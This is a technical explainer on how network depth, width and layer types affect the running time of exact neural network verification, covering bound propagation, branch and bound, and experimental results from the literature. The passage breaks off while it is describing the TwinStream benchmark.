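# How depth, width and layer types affect the time needed to verify a neural network exactly

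## What is exact verification, and where does its running time go?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in some region. The most studied property is robustness, which for an image classifier means that a correctly labelled photograph keeps its label when the pixels change by amounts too small to notice. Testing cannot prove this because there are too many altered images to try. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) give the example of a picture with 3,072 pixel values, which has 3^3072 versions if each value may stay the same or move one brightness step up or down. A verifier therefore has to reason about all the versions together.

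An exact verifier, which much of the literature calls complete, either proves the property or finds a counterexample, given enough time. An incomplete verifier computes a faster but more pessimistic estimate, and sometimes stops without an answer. Most exact verifiers run an incomplete one on smaller and smaller pieces of the problem until it settles every piece. The running time ranges from a fraction of a second to a timeout after an hour or more, depending partly on the network's depth, width and layer types.

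### The network and the property

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network takes the vector x from the previous layer, computes z = Wx + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to every entry. The output layer computes z without applying ReLU. Depth is the number of hidden layers with activations, and width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

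A robustness property is defined by an input x₀ and a perturbation radius ε. It holds if the correct class keeps the highest score at every input whose entries each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) express all such properties in the same form by adding a last layer with a single output, which is positive exactly when the correct class has the highest score. A verifier then finds the minimum of that output over these inputs and checks its sign. With one rival class, the output is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the rival's.

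Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and a margin m:

- h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)
- h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)
- m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

Let x₀ be (0, 0) and the radius 1, so that both inputs range from −1 to 1. The sum h₁ + h₂ reaches its maximum of 2 when x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, and the property holds. A network with thousands of neurons can't be checked by inspection, so a verifier needs a procedure.

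### Bounds on neurons and the 0/1 encoding

The procedure starts with pre-activation bounds, which are proven limits l and u on each neuron's input z over the whole region. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and its output equals its input. If u is at most 0, it is always off and its output is 0. Both cases are linear. A neuron with l below 0 and u above 0 is unstable, and unstable neurons make the problem hard. In the example, both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so both are unstable.

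Interval bound propagation passes a separate range for each neuron to the next layer. Here it gives h₁ and h₂ a range of 0 to 2 each and m a lower bound of −1.5, which is too low to prove anything. The bound is loose because the method allows h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2 together, although h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) represents the network exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and describe its output y by four inequalities:

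- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

Setting d = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting d = 1 forces y to equal z. Stable neurons need no such variable. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear program (LP), which is much easier to solve but allows pairs (z, y) that the neuron cannot produce. The allowed pairs fill a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whose upper edge lies on the line y = u(z − l)/(u − l). The triangle's area is |l|·u/2, so halving both bounds cuts the area by three quarters.

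In the example, this relaxation gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x₂ and shows that m is at least 0.5 − x₁, which is at least −0.5. This bound is closer to the true minimum than −1.5, but it is still negative, so it does not prove that m is positive.

An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues on a classifier of handwritten digits shows how much the quality of the bounds l and u matters. They computed the bounds once for the small region around each test image and once for the whole space of valid images, keeping the network, the property and everything else the same. With the second, looser set of bounds, the mean time to solve the MILP rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds on their 2017 solver, and the mean number of subproblems rose from 1.91 to about 650.

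### Branch and bound

When the relaxation leaves the sign of the minimum open, the verifier splits the problem. Bunel and colleagues show that several verifiers which looked unrelated all follow the same loop:

1. Pick an unsettled subproblem, for instance the one with the lowest bound so far.
2. Split it in two, usually by fixing one unstable neuron on in one half and off in the other. Splitting the range of an input value also works, mainly when there are few inputs.
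3. Compute a lower bound on the output in each half from a relaxation, and discard any half whose bound is above zero, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
4. Evaluate the real network at some points in each half. A negative output is a counterexample and ends the search.
5. Return to step 1 until no subproblem remains.

In the example, the search begins with the bound −0.5. Fixing h₁ off adds the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and sets h₁ to 0. The relaxation then gives m ≥ 0.5, which proves the property for that half. Fixing h₁ on leaves the bound at −0.5, reached at the point (1, 1), where h₂ is 1 in the relaxation but 0 in the real network. The real margin at (1, 1) is 0.5, so this point is not a counterexample, and the verifier splits again on h₂. With both neurons on, m = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5. With h₁ on and h₂ off, m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.5, so the property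 is proved after five bound computations.

Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the subproblem is linear and the bound is exact, so the method is complete. In the worst case, k unstable neurons require searching up to 2^k combinations of states, but real searches discard most of the tree early. A general-purpose MILP solver runs the same type of search internally, solving one LP per subproblem.

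### The number of subproblems and the cost of each

Apart from the initial computation of bounds, running time is the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time spent on each. Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems but increase the time spent on each.

Bunel and colleagues measured both on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Planet, an earlier verifier, took 1.5 milliseconds per subproblem. Their own reluBaB used the same splitting rule and relaxation but recomputed all neuron bounds in every subproblem, and took 1.69 seconds per subproblem. It was over a thousand times slower per subproblem but still solved considerably more properties in the time allowed. The two programs also used different LP solvers, so the recomputed bounds may not be the only reason it solved more. On a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, neither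 program solved any of the easier properties within 100 seconds. The method that did best there, BaBSR, uses rough neuron bounds and chooses which neuron to split with a score that is quick to compute.

Each subproblem takes longer to solve on a larger network. One LP took 0.17 seconds on that network and more than 2 seconds on a larger version with 4,804 ReLUs (more than 5 seconds elsewhere in the paper). At those speeds, the one-hour limit that Bunel and colleagues set allows about 21,000 subproblems on the smaller network and fewer than 1,800 on the larger one.

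To reduce this time, later verifiers replaced the LP solver with linear bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU). *Fast and Complete* (2020) reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of its day. However, plain bound propagation cannot use the constraint that a split adds, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 in the example, so its bounds are looser than the LP's and it cannot recognise combinations of splits that no input satisfies. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) fixed this by attaching a non-negative multiplier β to each split neuron. Any such β gives a valid bound, and a few steps of gradient ascent find a good one.

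Their results on a small image classifier called Base, over 100 robustness properties, show how much the two factors can change. With LPs, BaBSR averaged 2,368 seconds and 1,021 subproblems per property. With the new bounds and the same splitting rule, the averages were 226 seconds and 509,609 subproblems. The time per subproblem fell from about 2.3 seconds to under half a millisecond, which more than offset the 500-fold increase in their number. A better splitting rule then reduced the averages to 118 seconds and 208,018 subproblems. All of these averages include runs stopped at one hour. This happened to 36% of the LP runs, so the LP version's true count of subproblems is higher than the one shown.

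### What one round of bound propagation costs

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the method these newer verifiers use to compute bounds. CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle, and the lower line is y = αz for some α between 0 and 1. To bound a neuron, CROWN writes its input as a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, then replaces each output with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The result is a linear function of the outputs of the layer before that. CROWN repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs are left, where a closed formula gives the minimum of a linear function over a box. The cancellation of x₂ in the example was one such step.

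Suppose the network has L hidden layers of n neurons, all densely connected. Bounding every neuron of layer k at once means carrying an n × n matrix of coefficients backwards through k − 1 earlier layers. Passing the ReLUs of a layer only rescales the columns, which takes about n² operations. Passing its weights is a product of two n × n matrices, which takes about n³. Layer k therefore costs (k − 1)·n³, and since each layer's lines depend on bounds already computed for that layer, the verifier has to do this for every layer in turn:

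(0 + 1 + … + (L − 1))·n³ = L(L − 1)/2 · n³

This is of order L²n³. Zhang and colleagues give the same order for CROWN, and Müller and colleagues derive it for DeepPoly, a closely related method. Their layer counts include the output layer, which doesn't change the order. Doubling the depth multiplies the work by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. If the total number of neurons N = Ln stays fixed, L²n³ equals N²n, so bounding the same number of neurons takes more work when they are arranged in fewer, wider layers.

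Measured times follow the formula only loosely. In 2018, on a single thread, Zhang and colleagues needed 16.66 seconds for a network with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and 49.28 seconds for one with five hidden layers of 2,048. The time rose about threefold, whereas L²n³ predicts a five- to sixfold rise. Part of the difference arises because the last product in every chain involves the 3,072 input values, whose number does not grow with the width.

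A verifier does not have to recompute all the neuron bounds in every subproblem. If it keeps the ones it has and bounds only the final output, the coefficient matrix shrinks to a single row, as Wang and colleagues note, and the backward pass takes about L·n² operations. For three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, that is a thousandth of the work of recomputing all the bounds. However, the relaxation is looser because the old neuron bounds ignore the latest splits. BaBSR does update the neuron bounds after each split, but it uses fast estimates, whereas reluBaB solves LPs.

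Running time on a GPU also depends on how many operations can run in parallel. The substitutions for the neurons of one layer only read results from earlier layers, so they can all run in parallel, as Müller and colleagues point out, but the layers have to be processed one after another. While the processor has idle capacity, extra width therefore adds little time, whereas an extra layer always lengthens the sequence of steps. Once the processor is full, the cubic term dominates the running time. Memory also becomes a limit, because a layer of n neurons needs a matrix with n² coefficients. Müller and colleagues found that the standard GPU implementations of 2020 ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. So a wide network can need more time and memory per subproblem than a deep one with as many neurons, even when the deep one produces more subproblems.

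### One architecture, two running times

Two networks with the same architecture can take very different amounts of time to verify. Tjeng and colleagues verified two digit classifiers at a radius of 0.1, each with two convolutional layers, one dense layer and 4,804 ReLUs. One came from certified training, which minimises a proven bound on the worst-case loss. The other came from adversarial training, which fits the network to altered images found by an attack, here with an added penalty on large weights. Verification took an average of 3.52 seconds per image for the first network and 135.74 seconds for the second.

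| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Subproblems (mean) | Rival labels ruled out in advance (mean, of 9) | Mean time in 2017 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 1.91 | 6.57 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 3.14 | 135.74 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 8.18 | 6.87 | 46.33 |
| Two hidden layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 87 | 4.77 | 3.69 |
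| One hidden layer of 500, certified by another method | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 0.00 | 312.43 |

Tjeng and colleagues describe the difference in verification time between the first two rows as two orders of magnitude. The mean times they report differ by a factor of about 39, but the true factor is larger because the solver had a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, which left 3% of the test images undecided for the slower network. The adversarially trained network had 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and needed almost 400 times as many subproblems.

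On the faster network, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching, and computing bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds. With 121 unstable neurons, the worst case would have been 2^121 combinations, so the worst case is a poor guide to how much searching a solver does in practice. Size is a poor guide to running time too. The large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as the adversarially trained one but took about a third of the time.

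The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain running time. The one-layer network in the last row has fewer of them than the adversarially trained convolutional network but took more than twice as long. The verifier could not rule out any rival label for it in advance, so it had to compare the correct class with all nine. Bunel and colleagues found, on a small set of 27 networks, that properties are also harder to verify when they hold or fail by a narrow margin. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of unstable neurons, because training changed the weights, and with them the number of unstable neurons, the labels ruled out and the margins.

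Still, architecture most plausibly affects the search largely through unstable neurons. A larger network has more neurons that could be unstable. Depth also matters because bounds get looser from layer to layer, and looser bounds leave more neurons unstable. Architecture affects the time per subproblem more directly, through the L²n³ and L·n² scaling of bound propagation or the size of the LP.

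## Why do bounds loosen faster with depth than with width?

A verifier uses the bounds of one layer to compute the bounds of the next, so slack in an early layer reaches every later one. With interval bound propagation, each layer multiplies the slack by some factor. Adding a layer multiplies the slack again, while adding neurons to a layer only increases that layer's factor, in proportion to the square root of the width. Linear bound propagation avoids this source of slack but introduces slack at every unstable neuron, which can also grow from layer to layer.

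### Two layers that cancel

Take the two sums from the earlier example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, as a layer without ReLUs. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix

H = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

Both inputs range from −1 to 1, so both outputs range from −2 to 2, and interval bound propagation finds exactly these limits. Applying H a second time gives (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so both outputs still range from −2 to 2. But interval bound propagation keeps only the two ranges from the previous layer and combines them as if they were independent, so it gets −4 to 4.

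Each further pair of layers doubles the ratio of the computed width to the true width, because applying H twice multiplies the true values by 2 and the interval limits by 4. After 2k layers, the true radius (half the width of the output range) is 2^k and the computed radius is 4^k. Tightness is the width of the best possible output range divided by the width of the computed one, which is 1/2^k here. After ten layers, the computed range is 32 times as wide as the true one.

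H maps the square of possible inputs to a diamond standing on one corner, and the smallest upright box around that diamond has twice its area. The next layer receives the whole box, including the corners that no input can reach. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) calls this the wrapping effect. The term comes from numerical work on differential equations, where a solver that encloses its solutions in a box after every time step has the same problem.

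ReLUs do not remove the effect. If the biases are large enough to keep every neuron active, a ReLU network computes the same sums plus constants, and interval bounds loosen by the same factor.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula for a network of linear layers. With weight matrices W₁ to W_L and input radius ε for every input value, the radii are:

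- true radius: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε
- interval radius: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

The bars replace each entry of a matrix with its absolute value. The interval radius takes these absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel as they can in the true radius, where the multiplication comes first. With two copies of H, x₂ reaches the first output along two paths with weights 1 and −1. These weights sum to 0, but interval propagation adds their absolute values and gets 2.

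### Random weights

H is a matrix picked to make a point. To find the typical loss, Mao and colleagues considered weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. For a linear network with one hidden layer of width d, and so two weight matrices, they divide the expected true width by the expected interval width and get

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

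The square root comes from adding numbers with random signs. Each input value reaches each output along d paths, one per hidden neuron, and the weight of a path is the product of two random numbers. If both have standard deviation 1, the absolute value of their product averages 2/π. The interval method adds these absolute values, which gives a total of about 2d/π. The terms of the true sum have random signs, so its typical size is only about √(2d/π). The ratio of this size to the interval method's total is √(π/(2d)). The last line of the published proof gives √(π/d), which is too large by a factor of √2, but the paper's value of 0.056 for 500 neurons matches √(π/(2d)). The scale of the weights cancels out of the ratio, so no choice of scale at initialisation makes the bounds tighter in this sense.

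With more layers, the losses multiply. Mao and colleagues prove that a linear network with L weight matrices, whose narrowest hidden layer has width d, has a tightness of at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. Their proof groups the matrices in pairs and includes only the loss within each pair, so the true tightness can be much lower than this limit.

The calculation for one hidden layer can be extended to include the ignored losses, although the paper does not do this. A random normal matrix stretches a vector by a random factor that does not depend on the vector's direction. The factors from different hidden layers are therefore independent, and the expected tightness is the product of τ(d) over all hidden layers. The table applies both results to 300 hidden neurons.

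| Arrangement of 300 hidden neurons | τ of one layer | Upper limit from pairing | Product over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 300 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 2 layers of 150 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 6 layers of 50 | 0.176 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

Deeper arrangements have looser bounds because losses multiply across more layers, even though each narrower layer loses less, as the second column shows. Adding neurons to a network also loosens the bounds more when they form a new layer than when they widen an existing one. One hidden layer of 100 neurons has a tightness of 0.125. Adding 100 neurons to that layer lowers the tightness to 0.089, while putting them in a second layer lowers it to 0.016. A single layer would need about 6,400 neurons to be as loose as two layers of 100.

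Krukowski and colleagues reach the same rate for random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and which they consider a natural starting point for a deep network. With n neurons per layer and inputs from −1 to 1, the true radius of each output is about √(2n/π) after any number of layers, but the interval radius is about √(2n/π) raised to the power of the number of layers. For n = 100, each layer after the first makes the bounds about eight times looser. Four such matrices, which correspond to three hidden layers, give a tightness of 0.002, the same value as in the table.

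Both calculations leave out the ReLUs. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, Mao and colleagues derive a tightness of √2·τ(d). About half the neurons are off at any given input, so the layer acts like a linear layer of half the width. When they estimated the factor √2 ≈ 1.414 by random sampling, they got 1.417 for a dense network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. In untrained convolutional networks of various sizes, they also found that tightness fell exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, both with and without ReLUs.

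*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) compares several bounds on random networks with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The layer-by-layer interval bounds were too wide to plot next to the sampled outputs, so the paper reports them only in a table.

### What linear bounds keep

Linear bound propagation gives the right answer for H. It writes each neuron as a linear function of the input, so after two layers it has the formula 2x₁ instead of two separate ranges, and it puts in the limits of x₁ only at the end. Krukowski and colleagues illustrate the difference with two expressions:

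- A = 1 + x + 2y
- B = 1 − x − 2y + z

All three variables range from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds A and B separately and puts their sum between −5 and 9. Adding the formulas first gives A + B = 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3.

This example uses affine arithmetic, a method related to CROWN. Affine arithmetic carries linear functions forward from the input, whereas CROWN substitutes backwards from the neuron being bounded. A linear layer turns linear functions into other linear functions, so neither method loses precision over any number of consecutive linear layers. The output of an unstable ReLU is not a linear function of its input, so affine arithmetic replaces the ReLU with a linear function and adds a new variable to cover the largest difference between the two. Its running time depends on the input region as well as the network, because the region affects how many neurons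 are unstable and each unstable neuron adds a variable.

If every neuron is stable over the input region, the network is a single linear function there. Linear bound propagation is then exact at any depth, even where the interval bounds are a million times too wide. Linear bounds therefore loosen with depth only because of unstable neurons.

### How an unstable neuron loosens the next layer

The error at an unstable neuron has an exact maximum. The relaxation introduced earlier allows outputs up to the line y = u(z − l)/(u − l), which forms the upper edge of the triangle. The vertical distance between this line and the true output depends on z:

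- For z between l and 0, the ReLU outputs 0, and the distance is u(z − l)/(u − l), which rises with z.
- For z between 0 and u, the ReLU outputs z, and the distance is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which falls to 0 at z = u.

Both expressions equal −ul/(u − l) at z = 0, so this is the largest gap. With l = −2 and u = 2, the largest gap is 1, which is why the relaxation in the earlier example allowed h₂ = 1 at the point (1, 1), where the real output is 0.

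If l and u both double, the gap doubles. For symmetric bounds −r and r, the gap is r/2. The gap is always smaller than both u and |l|, so a neuron that is barely unstable loosens the bounds only a little. With l = −0.1 and u = 2, for example, the gap is about 0.095.

The gaps directly lower the bound on the output. In the fast lower bound that Bunel and colleagues use for choosing splits, each unstable neuron whose output contributes negatively to the final output lowers the bound by its gap times the size of its coefficient. BaBSR scores each neuron mainly by this term and one that involves its bias, so it tends to split the neurons whose gaps lower the bound the most.

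Gaps in one layer can also create unstable neurons in the next. Suppose the margin from the earlier example, 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, is instead the input z to a neuron in a second hidden layer. Its true range is 0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron is always on. The triangle relaxation gives a range of −0.5 to 2.5, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable, with a gap of 0.5 · 2.5/3 ≈ 0.42. Interval bounds give a range of −1.5 to 2.5 and a gap of about 0.94.

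This error also affects the third layer. In the relaxation, the second-layer neuron can output 0, although its real output is never below 0.5. A third-layer neuron that subtracts 0.4 from this output has a true input range of 0.1 to 2.1, but its computed range starts at −0.4, so it looks unstable too. Looser bounds therefore make some stable neurons look unstable and widen the gaps of neurons that were already unstable. Both effects loosen the bounds of the next layer.

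The error grows faster when a larger share of neurons is unstable, as a rough calculation shows. Take a layer of n neurons with bounds −r and r, followed by random weights with standard deviation 1/√n. If all n neurons are unstable, each has a gap of r/2. The upper limit of a neuron in the next layer includes the sum of these gaps multiplied by the positive weights, which is about 0.2·√n·r. For n = 100 this is 2r, twice the original bound. Linear bounds then grow by a factor of order √n per layer, much as interval bounds do. If only 5 of the 100 neurons are unstable, the sum is 0.1r, so little error accumulates.

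In this calculation, a wider layer adds more terms to one sum, while an extra layer starts from bounds that the previous layers have already enlarged. This suggests that linear bounds also loosen faster with depth than with width, but only when many neurons are unstable, which depends on the weights, the biases and the perturbation radius. The argument is weaker than the one for intervals because it relies on random weights and typical sizes rather than a proof. In a preliminary theoretical analysis, *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) also concludes that the tightness of linear bounds can depend heavily on how the trained network is configured.

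### What training changes

The formulas for random weights describe a network before training. Mao and colleagues also measured trained ReLU networks. Exact output ranges for these networks are slow to compute, so they defined a local tightness, the same ratio in the limit of a very small radius. In that limit every neuron stays active or inactive, so the network is linear. On a small digit classifier trained at a radius of 0.05, the local tightness differed from the true value, computed with a MILP, by less than 0.5% on average at radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

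Their main comparison uses a small convolutional network, with four layers by their own count, and the image dataset CIFAR-10. They trained it in five ways, at radii of 2/255 and 8/255:

- Adversarial training uses no proven bounds.
- COLT is a certified training method that does not use interval bounds.
- IBP-R adds interval bounds to the loss with a small weight.
- SABR computes interval bounds for a small box inside the full input region.
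- Interval training minimises the worst-case loss according to interval bounds over the whole region.

| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 (%) | Certified accuracy at 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 0.007 | 81.2 | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
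| Interval | 0.803 | 0.977 | 63.0 | 51.3 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences in the accuracy columns mean little. The differences in tightness are far too large to dismiss for this reason. After adversarial training at 2/255, interval bounds are about a thousand times too wide, while after interval training they are about 25% too wide. Training can therefore change tightness as much as adding several layers of random weights would.

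Interval training has this effect because its loss contains the product |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|, in which nothing cancels. The loss falls when the weights change so that less cancels in the true product. Mao and colleagues prove for linear networks, under two simplifying assumptions, that the extra gradient from the interval loss points towards higher tightness. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, interval training at increasing radii raised tightness to 0.98, while adversarial training over the same radii hardly changed it.

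High tightness restricts what a network can compute. For interval bounds to be exact in a linear network with two weight matrices, the product of the weights along each path from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. If none of the entries are zero, the signs in one row and one column of the product of the two matrices determine all its other signs. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, only 199 of the 10,000 signs can be chosen freely. This restriction is consistent with the drop in accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0% in the table.

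The same trade-off appears when depth changes. Mao and colleagues used interval training on convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers, counting the output layer, at a radius of 2/255. Tightness was high in the shallow networks, dropped to a minimum at 7 layers, and then rose again. The share of training images that interval bounds could certify increased up to 7 layers and then fell. In their explanation, training beyond 7 layers has to restrict the weights so much to keep the interval bounds usable that the network fits the data less well.

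So a deeper network doesn't have to have looser interval bounds if it is trained to keep them tight. But every network in this sweep had interval training, and the rise after 7 layers lowered accuracy. The sweep does not show that bounds would tighten with depth under adversarial or ordinary training.

Width has a milder effect after training too. When Mao and colleagues varied the width of the 7-layer network from half to 16 times the standard size, tightness fell gradually and the certified share of training images kept rising, by smaller and smaller amounts. They also trained dense networks with six hidden layers on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1:

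| Width of each hidden layer | Tightness | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.871 | 85.70 | 67.71 |
| 200 | 0.857 | 88.42 | 73.77 |
| 400 | 0.803 | 90.31 | 79.89 |

In a random linear network, quadrupling the width halves the factor of each hidden layer, so six such layers would divide the tightness by 64. Here tightness fell by only 8%, and certified accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. On the 7-layer convolutional network, most gains from extra width were below one percentage point. Doubling the width with IBP-R at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy by slightly more, from 60.87% to 62.03%. In one setting, interval training at 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%.

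A narrow layer can itself loosen bounds. Mao and colleagues studied a linear network that compresses high-dimensional data to k numbers and then reconstructs them. The network can reconstruct single points without loss if the data vary in only k directions, but it cannot do the same for boxes. For random directions, the interval radius grows by a factor of about 0.64·k, while the true radius grows by about 0.8·√k. If k equals the number of input values, the network can pass its input through unchanged, and neither radius grows. Extra width can therefore let training find weights with tight bounds. The formula for random weights does not account for this.

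None of these figures measures the looseness of linear bounds. At the very small radii for which Mao and colleagues define local tightness, no neuron is unstable, and linear bound propagation would be exact. An adversarially trained network with a tightness of 0.001 has useless interval bounds, but its CROWN bounds may be good at a small radius. In the first table in this section on training, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 even though its tightness is only 0.033. When Mao and colleagues made the boxes in SABR smaller on the 7-layer network, certified accuracy also rose as tightness fell, until tightness dropped below 0.5. For these results they used MN-BaB, an exact verifier with tighter bounds than intervals, so the network's interval bounds did not need to be tight.

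### From loose bounds to longer searches

Loose neuron bounds lengthen the search because they weaken the relaxation in every subproblem. Bunel and colleagues tested this in 2020 by giving a MILP solver the same networks and properties with bounds of different quality. One version computed l and u by interval propagation. Another computed them one layer at a time by solving linear programs with the triangle relaxation. On the aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the version with interval bounds was much slower.

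A third version loosened the bounds slightly by replacing both l and u with the larger of their absolute values, which makes the range symmetric and at least as wide. It also performed worse on the collision avoidance networks than the versions with the original linear-programming bounds. Since the solver and the network stayed the same, the quality of the bounds most likely explains these differences.

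A second experiment compared a shallow network with a deep one. The shallow network predicts whether two vehicles will collide and has ReLU layers of 40 and 19 neurons with max-pooling between them. The deep network was one of the collision avoidance networks. Bunel and colleagues shrank the input region step by step around the point where the output is lowest, which is what happens when a verifier splits on input values. At each step they computed a lower bound on the output twice, once with the old relaxation and only the input limits changed, and once after recomputing all the neuron bounds. Recomputing improved the bound on both networks, but more on the deep one.

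The layer-by-layer argument predicts this result. In a deep network, tightening a bound in the first layer narrows the gaps there, which tightens the bounds in the second layer, and so on through the network. A verifier that keeps its old bounds misses all of these improvements.

Whether recomputing bounds saves time overall depends on how long the recomputing takes. In the 2020 tests described above, reluBaB recomputed every bound and still beat Planet on the deeper collision avoidance networks. On the shallow vehicle networks, however, Planet was among the fastest solvers and reluBaB was much slower than all the others.

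These comparisons support the idea that depth loosens bounds and that looser bounds lengthen the search, but they do not isolate the effect of depth, because the vehicle and aircraft networks also differ in their tasks, the properties being verified and their use of max-pooling. Isolating it would require networks that differ only in their number of layers.

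## What happens when only the depth or only the width is changed?

Few published experiments change only a network's depth or width and keep the rest of the problem the same. In these experiments, wider networks took longer to verify. Deeper networks also took longer with most verifiers, although one verifier became faster. Only one experiment added layers while keeping the total number of neurons fixed. Verification time could also rise in that experiment, but it used one verifier from 2017 and networks of only 256 neurons.

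Strictly speaking, no experiment can change depth or width alone. An extra layer adds neurons unless the other layers shrink, and a network of a different size needs new weights. The new weights change the margin and the number of unstable neurons, which both affect the running time. The value of each experiment therefore depends on what the researchers kept the same.

### One parameter at a time

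Bunel and colleagues designed PCAMNIST, a set of 27 problems, to study these effects separately. Each network predicts whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its inputs come from a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of pixel values that vary most across the images. Using more or fewer of these combinations changes the number of inputs without changing the task.

The base network has 10 inputs and four hidden layers of 25 neurons, and its property holds with a margin of 1,000. The other problems change one parameter each:

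- the number of inputs, from 5 to 784
- the number of hidden layers, from 2 to 7
- the width of every layer, from 10 to 100
- the margin, from −10,000 to 10,000, where a negative margin means that the property is false

Each verifier ran for up to two hours per problem on one processor core. The table lists the networks that differ in depth or width. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude biases.

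| Hidden layers × width | Neurons | Weights | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 25 | 50 | 900 | 95.71 |
| 3 × 25 | 75 | 1,525 | 96.05 |
| 4 × 25 (base) | 100 | 2,150 | 96.09 |
| 5 × 25 | 125 | 2,775 | 95.90 |
| 6 × 25 | 150 | 3,400 | 95.20 |
| 7 × 25 | 175 | 4,025 | 96.07 |
| 4 × 10 | 40 | 410 | 95.75 |
| 4 × 15 | 60 | 840 | 95.81 |
| 4 × 50 | 200 | 8,050 | 96.00 |
| 4 × 100 | 400 | 31,100 | 95.75 |

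Wider networks took longer to verify, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the larger number of ReLUs. The curves for almost all the verifiers had a similar shape, so they suspect that some properties are inherently hard to verify, whichever program is used. They also warn against generalising from so few networks.

The discussion of the PCAMNIST results does not mention depth, even though six of the networks differ only in the number of layers. Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) write in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* that performance in the 2018 version of the study also varied with the number of layers, but they do not give the direction or size of the effect. PCAMNIST therefore supports a conclusion about width but none about depth.

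Even a depth curve would not show whether depth or width adds more running time per neuron. The widest network has 400 neurons and the deepest has only 175, so the widest could take longer simply because it is larger. The closest match is between seven layers of 25 neurons and four layers of 50, which have 175 and 200 neurons in total. But the wider network has twice as many weights, which makes each linear program larger.

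Accuracy is less of a problem here, because all ten networks score between 95.2% and 96.1%. The margin is harder to compare because it is an absolute number, and one network's outputs may vary over a much larger range than another's. A margin of 1,000 can therefore be large for one network and small for another.

### Networks with a known answer

An earlier experiment did produce a result on depth. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, built 81 networks called TwinStream, each consisting of two identical halves. Both halves receive the same input x and compute the same value s(x). The last layer subtracts one half from the other and adds a positive constant m:

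output = s(x) − s(x) + m = m

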